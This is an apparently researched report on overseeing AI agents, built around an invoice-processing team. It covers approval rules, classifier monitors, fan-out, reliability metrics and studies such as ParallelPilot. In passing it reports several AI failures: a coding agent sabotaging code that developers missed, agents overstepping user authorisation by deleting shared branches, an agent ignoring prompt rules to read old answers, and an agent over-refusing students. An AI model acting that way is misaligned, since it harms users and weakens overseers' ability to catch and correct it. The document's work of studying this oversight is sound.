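### Authority and trust in a chain of agents

Suppose the orchestrator sends foreign invoices to a translation company's agent, which passes some of them to another company's agent. The company running the orchestrator has no agreement with the third company and may not know it is involved.

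Under the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, each party is responsible to the one that hired it. The translation company must check its subcontractor's work and is as responsible for it as for its own. It returns the translations with a signed record of these checks, and the first company then checks both. If a mistranslation leads to a loss, the first company claims against the translation company, which can in turn claim against the subcontractor.

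In a long chain, this could leave nobody clearly answerable to the person who made the original request. The framework therefore adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask that person for new authority. An AI agent can't pay compensation, so its acceptance of liability matters only if a company will pay on its behalf.

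Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between reputation, an agent's public record of past work, and trust, one delegator's own judgment of whether the agent can do a particular task. An agent may have an excellent reputation and still not be trusted with a high-stakes job. They propose giving new or unproven agents low spending caps and compulsory oversight, then more freedom as their record improves. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour became suspicious, software would cancel its permissions and any it had passed on to other agents.

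An agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate credentials for different kinds of work instead of a single score. This suits language models, whose abilities are very uneven. A model with a good record on simple invoices may still handle disputed ones badly. The accounts manager should also lower her trust whenever the model or its instructions change, because the record then comes partly from a different system.

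Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, so the framework as a whole is a proposal. Some of its parts are older. In 1980, computer scientists described a system in which agents bid for tasks, and in 2014, security researchers published a way to narrow access permissions as they pass from one program to another. Kim and colleagues' results give some support to checking work before combining it. But Tomašev and colleagues do not test firebreaks, their scheme for adjusting trust, or their more ambitious idea of open markets in which agents bid for work and put down deposits.

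The technical standards would also have to change. Tomašev and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, as giving an agent either full use of a tool or none. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents exchange tasks, doesn't require proof that a task is complete. Most organisations don't need such markets yet. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools.

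### AI agents as managers

An orchestrator can follow a fixed plan, or it can manage the work itself by dividing tasks, choosing workers and changing the plan as it goes. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) calls the second kind a manager agent and proposes it as a research challenge.

They model a workflow as a partially observable stochastic game, which means that several parties act, chance affects the results and nobody sees everything. At any moment, the state of the workflow is

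s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩.

G is a graph showing which tasks must finish before others can start. W is the set of human and AI workers, C is their messages and X is what they have produced so far. U is the client's preferences, such as how much speed matters compared with cost, and these may change during the work. The manager can see the task graph but may not see the workers' detailed logs or the client's preferences. At each step, it can inspect something, alter the graph, assign a task or send a message. It receives a reward for achieving the client's goals and penalties for breaking constraints.

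The workers may have goals of their own, so the manager's best strategy depends on what strategies they choose. Masters and colleagues suggest looking for a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own, and nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. This defines the problem, but their experiments used a language model as the manager and did not calculate the best strategy.

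The researchers built a simulator called MA-Gym, in which AI agents and simulated people carried out 20 workflows, such as launching an airline or negotiating a contract. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, managed each workflow five times in each of three ways. It either reasoned step by step about its next action, assigned every task at the start, or had to take actions chosen at random.

| Manager | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints followed (0 to 1) |
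|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The step-by-step manager followed the constraints best but achieved fewer goals than the manager that assigned everything at once. It was also slow, averaging 46.9 hours, because tasks waited for the simulated people to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything at the start was much faster in 16 of the 20 workflows but meant less contact with the client. The manager that did this had its largest advantage in goals in workflows with a lot of practical action, such as marketing campaigns. In workflows made up mostly of documents and audits, the step-by-step manager was still clearly better at following constraints.

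Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. Another possible explanation is that they stopped each workflow after 100 management actions, which would hamper a manager that assigns tasks one at a time. The scores are also hard to interpret, since the random manager finished none of its tasks and still got 0.135 for achieving goals. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 divided tasks 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and achieved more goals, but it still neglected the client and broke constraints. Later models may manage better.

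For the invoice team, these results favour an orchestrator with little discretion. The steps are the same every day, so it doesn't need to redesign them, and it shouldn't be able to relax a rule to clear the queue.

### The invoice team's delegation record

The accounts manager's record might look like this. About 40 of the 1,000 invoices each day are for more than $5,000.

| Item | What the accounts manager decided |
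|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay suppliers the right amount, on time, for goods and services that the company ordered and received. |
| Accountable owner | The accounts manager. |
| Orchestrator | Gives each invoice to one worker, sends the prepared payment to the checking agent and passes problems to a person. It cannot edit or approve payments. |
| Six workers | Match each invoice to its purchase order and delivery record, then fill in the payment form. |
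| Checking agent | Compares the form with the original documents and passes or rejects it. It cannot edit the form. |
| Finished result | The company has paid the right supplier the right amount once, or a person has taken over the invoice. |
| Access | Agents can read invoices, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier records. Only workers can prepare payments. No agent can change bank details or create other agents. |
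| Payment | The software pays $5,000 or less once the checking agent passes the form. Above $5,000, it also requires a person's approval. The limit applies to the whole invoice and to the total paid to one supplier in a day. |
| Spending and time | At most $0.50 of computing, ten minutes and two attempts per invoice, and $200 of computing a day for the team. |
| Stop and ask about an invoice | The purchase order is missing, the amounts disagree, the bank details differ from those on file, the invoice may be a duplicate, it contains instructions to the agent, or it has reached a limit. |
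| Stop the whole team | The checking agent rejects more than 5 percent of payments in an hour, or a payment may have gone to the wrong account. |
| After a change of model or instructions | For one week, a person approves every payment above $500. |

The daily limit for each supplier keeps the agents from accidentally bypassing the approval rule. A worker might see two deliveries on a $9,000 invoice and prepare two payments of $4,500, neither of which would need approval by itself.

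The agents can still pay for something the company never wanted. If an employee enters the wrong quantity on a purchase order and the supplier delivers it, all the documents will match. If the invoice is for $5,000 or less, nobody will check the payment before it goes out.

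## How closely to supervise and how many agents one person can oversee

The accounts manager lets the invoice team pay up to $5,000 without asking anyone. She could have been stricter and approved every payment herself, or looser and read through the payments at the end of the week. Her choice determines how much of her time each agent takes, and so how many agents she can oversee.

A person can approve every action, approve only the risky ones, watch the agents and step in when needed, or review the work afterwards. Most organisations will need some combination. Requiring approval can prevent an irreversible mistake, which a later review can only detect.

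### Approving every action

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so the user can see what it is about to do and refuse. Asking first makes sense when the user is new to the agent or when one wrong command could delete a customer database.

Approval requests become routine. Users accept 93 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time they pay less attention to what they are approving. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. The 93 percent doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most of the requests may be harmless. But even a careful user would find it hard to stay alert while reading about thirteen acceptable requests for every one she refused.

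*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence that people miss things. In a study of more than 100 developers working with a coding agent that sabotaged their code, 94 percent failed to notice. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code, and some said afterwards that they hadn't dwelt on the alerts.

Requiring approval for every step also limits the agent to the person's working hours, so it can't do much of a 200-step task overnight.

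### Approving only risky actions

The simplest way to cut the number of requests is a fixed rule, such as the invoice team's $5,000 limit. Everyone can understand it and software can enforce it. But the limit won't catch a wrong payment of $4,900, and for some kinds of work such a rule is hard to write. Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script, whose safety depends on what the script contains.

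Anthropic and Cursor therefore have a second AI model, called a classifier, judge the agent's actions before they take effect. In Claude Code's "auto mode", ordinary software first allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. The classifier judges the rest. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and if it decides to block, it reasons through the case more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts a person to step in.

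Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of the code), and it tried to delete the shared copies as well. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of the unauthorised ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. The quick first decision alone would have missed 6.6 percent of the unauthorised actions, but it would have blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones, bringing back many of the interruptions.

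The 17 percent figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic says that auto mode is safer than no approval but may be worse than careful approval by a person, and it advises against relying on it for high-stakes systems.

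Cursor's figures look better, though they come from the vendor itself. Its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats lead to at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously blocked roughly 40 percent of actions. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the classifier lets risky actions through, which matters more because a classifier that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

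*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI checker faces the same risks as the agents it checks. This objection would also apply to the AI monitors that laboratories use on their own agents. Anthropic's design partly addresses it by not showing the classifier the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can therefore mislead the agent but can't address the classifier directly.

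### Watching and intervening

A supervisor can also let the agent work and interrupt only when something goes wrong. This doesn't slow the agent down, and it saves her attention for the cases that need it, but it works only if she is watching at the right moment. Developers told Long and colleagues that they missed alerts while absorbed in another task, or came back to find an agent waiting for an answer. She can't realistically read everything either, because coding agents produce text about six to nine times as fast as the average adult reads, according to figures Long and colleagues cite.

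The largest study of how people supervise agents in practice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers had built on its models. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records and did not read them.

Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

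Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but they approve fewer individual actions and step in when they see a problem. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Are experienced users still paying attention?

The Decoder, a technology news site, summed up the finding by saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones. They intervene in only 9% of turns, but half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less, and most probably need no correction.

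Many of the interruptions weren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people corrected the agent or supplied missing technical information 32 percent of the time. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct the agent or supply missing information in only about 3 percent of turns.

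Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also have less need to interrupt because, by default, they must approve each action and can refuse it. This fits Anthropic's view that people change how they supervise, but it doesn't show that they supervise as well as before.

The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been quicker to interrupt from the beginning.

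The study doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many harmful actions they let pass, and the sabotage experiment is a reason not to assume they did well. The fall in interventions at Anthropic is ambiguous too, since employees might step in less because the agent has improved or because they have stopped checking its work. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Anyone who uses the intervention rate as a performance measure will have the same difficulty telling the two explanations apart.

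Anthropic's reading is plausible for programming, where tests expose many mistakes and developers can usually undo a code change. It is less convincing for other work. The study covers one company's models, and Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

An agent can make the supervisor's job easier by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and most often it asked the user to choose between approaches. But this helps only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

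### Reviewing afterwards

When a supervisor reviews the work at the end, the agent never has to wait for her, and she can check it when it suits her. She also sees the whole result. The head of the research group whose agent kept turning away students might have approved each refusal individually, but she could have spotted the pattern in a weekly list.

Review comes too late if the agent has already sent money or deleted the only copy of a file. Review can also take longer than people expect. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single user task. An adult reading at the average speed of 238 words per minute would need over 13 minutes to read that much, not counting the time needed to judge whether it is right.

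*Law at the Speed of AI* cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found that human oversight is hardest to scale when a task is easy to do but hard to verify. An agent can write a plausible legal memo in minutes, but a lawyer may need an hour to check it, so if ten agents each write one, she may need ten hours to check them all.

Anthropic opposes regulations that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It thinks the focus should be on whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence that people approve actions out of habit supports its argument against mandatory approval. Its alternative is harder to verify, because auditors can count approvals more easily than they can tell whether someone was paying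 attention.

### Calculating fan-out

In management, the span of control is the number of workers one person can adequately oversee. Robotics researchers faced the same question when one operator began to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed an estimate called fan-out in 2003.

The estimate starts with how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Call this time NT. The operator then needs some time, IT, to get it working properly again. A full cycle lasts NT + IT, so one robot takes up this share of the operator's time:

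IT / (NT + IT).

If every robot needs the same share, the operator runs out of time when the shares add up to 1. The largest number she can run is therefore

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

The 1 stands for the robot that is getting her attention while the others work.

The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. It takes up 5 minutes in every 25, or a fifth of the supervisor's time, so she can supervise five agents (20 / 5 + 1 = 5).

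This assumes that she responds immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators who each controlled several drones and argued that the estimate must include the time drones spend waiting for the operator. A drone may wait because she is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If each agent in the example also waits 5 minutes, adding this to IT gives 20 / (5 + 5) + 1 = 3.

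In a simulation of several identical drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent.

Adding the waiting time to IT is exact if the supervisor spends those 5 minutes working out what the agent has been doing, because that takes her attention. If the agent is only waiting while she helps another, she loses no time, and three is a cautious estimate that avoids leaving agents idle. A company might accept some idle agents, since they cost far less than idle employees, whereas a drone left waiting too long could crash.

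### Why the real number is lower

With exactly five agents, the calculation works only if they need the supervisor one after another, at regular intervals. If one fails unexpectedly and takes 30 minutes to sort out, the other four will all reach the end of their 20 minutes and stop, and she will have no spare time to clear the backlog.

This gets worse when the agents' tasks differ. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the effort of switching between robots was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. The operator has to find out what has happened since she last looked, and if the robots are of different types, she also has to remember what each can do. Someone with five agents on five unrelated projects will therefore need more than the 5 minutes it takes when the agents do similar work.

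Interaction time (IT) also grows with the number of agents, because the operator takes longer to decide which one to help next. Software can make that decision, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich describe a system that directs the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress. If one robot has a broken wheel, the system will keep sending her back to it, even though she should abandon it.

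The hardest value to measure for an AI agent is neglect time (NT). It ends when the work falls below an acceptable standard, which may be long before the agent asks for help. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a similar problem with robots, which could seem to be approaching a target while heading into a dead end. If a coding agent misreads the request after ten minutes and carries on for an hour, its NT is ten minutes. A company that uses the time between an agent's questions as its NT will overestimate how many agents its staff can run.

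The supervisor's trust also affects neglect time (NT). People who don't trust a robot step in sooner, which shortens NT, and people who trust it too much may leave it alone too long.

A high fan-out isn't valuable in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets it go unattended for longer, but no more work gets done. Detailed instructions may let an agent work alone for longer, but the time spent writing them counts towards interaction time (IT).

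Olsen and Goodrich also suggest measuring fan-out directly, by giving someone more robots than she can use and counting at intervals how many are working effectively. A company could do the same with agents. If a developer starts ten and on average only four are doing useful work, the other six aren't helping much.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

Better tools might let one person oversee more agents by making the agents easier to track. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a program called ParallelPilot to test this. Before the work starts, it shows which tasks depend on one another and which would change the same file. It then records what each agent does and shows every agent's status on one screen, highlighting those that have finished or need an answer.

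Sixteen developers from the company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked for up to 20 minutes on one small software project with it and on another without it, with the order varied between participants. Each project had six tasks. Two changed the same file, one depended on another, and the rest could be done separately.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
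| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The developers completed tasks 63 percent faster and ran about one more agent at a time. The last four rows are the participants' own ratings. They found it much easier to notice when an agent needed their attention, but the small increases in control and in success at redirecting agents weren't statistically significant. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest real improvement.

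Some participants said the tool made them think less about the work. One said they tended to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions. Others said that having to check each agent's window themselves reminded them what it was doing. One compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who knows the overall plan but has less of the detail needed to step in.

The gain in speed is also smaller than it seems for anyone responsible for the code. The researchers checked that the changes existed, but the developers didn't have to review the code or combine it into a finished product. In a normal job, review would take up part of the time saved. Twenty minutes is too short to show what happens when someone returns to an agent after a long break, such as lunch. The developers got ParallelPilot's planning help, its status screen and a short training video together, so nobody can tell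 how much each contributed to the improvement.

In terms of fan-out, ParallelPilot probably reduced the interaction time people spent finding out which agent needed them. It did little to help them check whether the work was right, and the time spent checking grows with every agent that finishes a task.

### Mental overload

The fan-out formula does not account for people getting tired over the day. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. They use "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than a person can cope with. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and slower decisions.

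Fourteen percent of people who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload, Fortune (2026) reported. Among those with brain fry, 34 percent intended to leave their employer, compared with 25 percent of those without it.

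These are associations in a survey, so they don't show that overseeing agents caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both use more AI and be more tired. Oversight in the survey also included reading and interpreting chatbot text, which is different from running a team of agents. BCG advises companies on AI, though a finding that AI tires people doesn't obviously help that business.

The rate varied by occupation, with ITPro reporting 26 percent for marketing, 18 percent for software development and about 9 percent for management and leadership. The rate for managers may be lower because they are used to supervising work they don't do themselves, or because they run fewer agents. We can't tell which from the survey, so it would be risky to take the low figure as a sign that managers can handle more agents.

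### How many agents people run

Few people run large teams of agents directly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities analysed a week's use of the coding agent Codex. They counted agents as running at once if their work overlapped for at least 30 seconds. The table compares their results with what developers told Long and colleagues in interviews and what Brian Elliott, an adviser on the future of work, said in a Financial Times column republished by The Irish Times.

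| Who | Agents running at once |
|---|---|
| Codex users on personal accounts | 64% never ran more than one |
| Codex users in organisations outside OpenAI | 67% never ran more than one |
| OpenAI staff | 11% never ran more than one, and 29% reached five or more |
| 14 experienced developers | Most ran two to four, and three was the most common number |
| Brian Elliott | No more than two or three |

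People who run agents in parallel typically report running between two and five. Elliott has heard people say that engineers should use ten at once, which he considers a massive mental load. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to other workplaces, because they know the technology well and face no limits on how much they use it. Someone who briefly ran five agents at once also did not necessarily supervise five all day.

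These figures count running agents and don't measure how well people checked the work. The number one person can oversee adequately may be smaller, or larger if the work is suitable. One developer in the interviews had given 20 cloud agents small, separate problems, which is possible if each agent can work alone for a long time and its result takes a minute to check.

### The invoice team's workload

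The accounts manager has eight agents, more than most of these developers have, but she doesn't have to follow what each one is doing. Her work comes from the cases they escalate. Suppose they escalate 60 invoices a day: the 40 above $5,000 and 20 with a problem such as a missing purchase order. At 4 minutes each, reviewing them takes 4 hours. If the number rises to 120, reviewing them takes 8 hours and fills her day.

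Fan-out gives the same limit. With 60 escalations in an eight-hour day, each of the six workers sends her ten cases, or one every 48 minutes. Each worker runs for 44 minutes without her and then needs 4 minutes of her attention, so she could oversee 44 / 4 + 1 = 12 workers, who would send her 120 cases a day at this rate.

But this holds only if the extra workers process extra invoices. If the company divided the same 1,000 invoices among twelve workers, she would still get about 60 cases, so she should plan around the number of cases rather than the number of agents. The workers can start on the next invoice while she decides, but the supplier has to wait for her answer. If the agents work overnight and all 60 cases are there in the morning, she will take almost four hours to reach the last one.

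She could get through 120 cases in 4 hours by spending only 2 minutes on each, but then she would start approving them out of habit. Reducing the number of cases would be better. If 15 of the 20 problem invoices come from one supplier that leaves out the purchase order number, a phone call to the supplier would save her an hour a day. To check that she is still paying attention, she could ask a colleague to occasionally add a test invoice with a known error.

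The other 940 invoices go through without anyone looking at them. Reviewing a random 20 each day takes her another 80 minutes. If 1 percent of these payments are wrong, one day's sample has only an 18 percent chance of including a wrong payment, but over 20 working days the chance is 98 percent. She will probably find a recurring fault within a month, but she will miss most individual mistakes.

The week after a change of model or instructions will be the hardest, because her own rules then require a person to approve every payment above $500. That could easily add another 60 cases a day, leaving her no time to review the smaller payments just when the agents' behaviour is least familiar. She should find a second approver before making the change.

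## Measuring how well agents work

After a month, the accounts manager's software shows that her agents process 1,000 invoices a day and get 98 percent of them right. These figures don't show how much it costs to process an invoice correctly, how serious the mistakes are, or whether the agents would get the same invoice right a second time. She needs several measures, because any one of them can improve while the work as a whole gets worse.

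| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified task success | Results that pass an independent check ÷ tasks attempted | How serious the failures are, and faults the check doesn't cover |
| Consistency | Tasks on which all of several repeated runs succeed ÷ tasks tested | Whether the test tasks resemble the real work |
| Cost per correct result | (Agents + human review + repairs) ÷ correct results | Errors nobody has found |
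| Escalation rate | Cases the agents hand to a person ÷ all cases | Whether they handed over the right ones |
| Intervention rate | Runs that a person stops, corrects or redirects ÷ all runs | Whether a low rate means good work or an inattentive supervisor |
| Errors found after delivery | Errors that come to light later ÷ results delivered | Errors nobody looked for, or that take months to appear |
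| Rule violations | Runs that break a rule ÷ all runs | How much harm each violation does |
| Human review time | Minutes of review ÷ results reviewed | Whether the reviewer was paying attention |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting measures like these separately and setting a minimum for each before testing starts. In a single combined score, a team's low costs could offset its payments to the wrong suppliers. The paper also counts forbidden actions that an agent attempted but software blocked. If the payment software stops twenty payments to unknown bank accounts, the company loses nothing, but the manager still needs to know that the agents attempted them.

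### Checking that the work is right

An agent can finish a task and still get it wrong. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that builds a program without any error message, but the program has bugs or doesn't do what the user wanted. For the invoice team, verified success should mean that the bank's records and the original documents show one payment of the right amount to the right supplier.

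Evidence of how well an agent works has to come from somewhere the agent can't influence. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), researchers kept three records of every run: what the model proposed, what the software carried out, and a separate recalculation of the result. Prompt instructions didn't stop one agent from reading old answers, so the researchers concluded that the software should enforce any rule that matters. They also found that a check can be too narrow. One test covered only some of the frequencies in an electrical signal and put the distortion at a few percent, when the full signal showed about 41 percent.

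A vendor's reported success rate is unverified until someone repeats the measurement on the buyer's own work. Salesforce reports that its Help Agent resolves around 85 percent of cases without human help. That figure could include customers who gave up, so a buyer should ask how the company counts them. The buyer should also ask which questions reach the agent, how many attempts it gets and who decides whether an answer was right.

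### Why average success isn't enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on 98 percent of runs, and a failure on one run makes a failure on the next no more or less likely. The chance that five runs in a row all succeed is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90,

or about 90 percent. For 50 runs in a row it is only 36 percent. A 98 percent success rate is therefore less impressive if a job has many steps that all have to work.

Real errors are often not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. If the agents always get the same 98 percent of invoices right and always get the other 2 percent wrong, perhaps because those are handwritten, their average is still 98 percent. But if the manager ran each invoice five times, 98 percent would succeed all five times, compared with about 90 percent if every run had an independent 2 percent chance of failing.

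Errors can also cluster because they share a cause. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, all six workers may misread the new one, since they are copies of the same agent. Twenty errors a day gives the same monthly average as 19 perfect days followed by one day with 400 errors, but the manager could handle the steady errors much more easily.

Researchers use three measures to tell these patterns apart. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, start from ρ, the agent's probability of succeeding at a particular task. Averaged over all tasks, the measures are

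pass@1 = average of ρ,

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ,

pass^k = average of ρᵏ.

The average success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) applied all three to office work in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 tasks for areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance, and had 18 models attempt each one 20 times. In a typical task, a simulated customer asks for a refund and gives further details only if the agent asks. Software then checks the company's records and fails the agent if it changed the wrong thing, missed something or made an extra change.

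Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5 percent, and succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5 percent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, that second figure would have been only about 0.03 percent (0.665²⁰), so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, averaged 51.7 percent. It succeeded at least once on 89 percent of tasks but in all 20 attempts on only 11 percent, so its failures were spread across most of the tasks.

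With an agent like Opus 5, the manager can find out which kinds of task go wrong and give those to a person. An agent like Qwen might fail at almost any task, so she has to check everything it does. She can let it retry after a failure only if a check can tell good attempts from bad ones and she can undo the bad ones. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had already changed the records, so both conditions can be hard to meet.

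The best model may also depend on whether someone checks the work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 for 9. A developer who can run several attempts and test them would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

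An agent's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate parts of computer screens, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of 278 tasks in each of two rounds. But about 48 tasks had a different outcome the second time, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

### How many tests to run

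The manager can spend her testing budget on more invoices or on more attempts at the same ones. Milletarì and Kundu show what each achieves. If she tests M randomly chosen invoices N times each, the variance of her estimate of average success (a measure of how far chance may throw it off) is

(τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ) / N) / M.

Here τ² is how much the true chance of success varies between invoices. More attempts at each invoice reduce only the second term. If she ran the same ten invoices a thousand times, she would know almost exactly how well the agents do on those ten but still know little about the rest. To estimate the average, she should test many different invoices, and repeat some of them to measure consistency.

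Estimates of consistency can be unreliable too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet was run repeatedly on 87 tasks, its results varied on 25 percent of them. In a separate round on 50 of those tasks, with the same settings, its results varied on 46 percent.

### Research on agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, is the broadest attempt to measure reliability. It borrows ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and proposes twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety is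 how often it breaks rules and with what consequences.

Some of the formulas are simple. For outcome consistency, if p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it means little without the success rate. The robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 60 percent when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75.

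The safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations).

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4 percent of its runs therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one with serious violations in 1 percent, although most companies would much rather have the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but severe mistakes.

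The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the study left out 24 in which other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answers in the key.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the kind of mistake the accounts manager most needs to prevent.

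The study is limited because the researchers used one agent design for each set of tasks and had a language model judge the rule violations. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or the other models released since, which may be more reliable.

A company might tell its agents to ask for help when they are unsure. How well this works depends on how closely their stated confidence matches their actual success. Rabanser and colleagues found that the match was better in recent models, but stated confidence can still be far off, including far too low. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32 percent. If they had escalated every case where their confidence was below 50 percent, people would probably have spent most of their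 time reviewing correct work.

Most of this evidence comes from tests rather than from agents at work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 355 papers and finds that controlled evaluations are common, while evidence from real engineering work or long-term operation is more limited. The accounts manager can use published tests to choose a model, but she has to measure her own team to find out how well it processes her invoices.

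### What a correct invoice costs

The cost per correct result is

(cost of agents + cost of human review + cost of repairs) / number of correct results.

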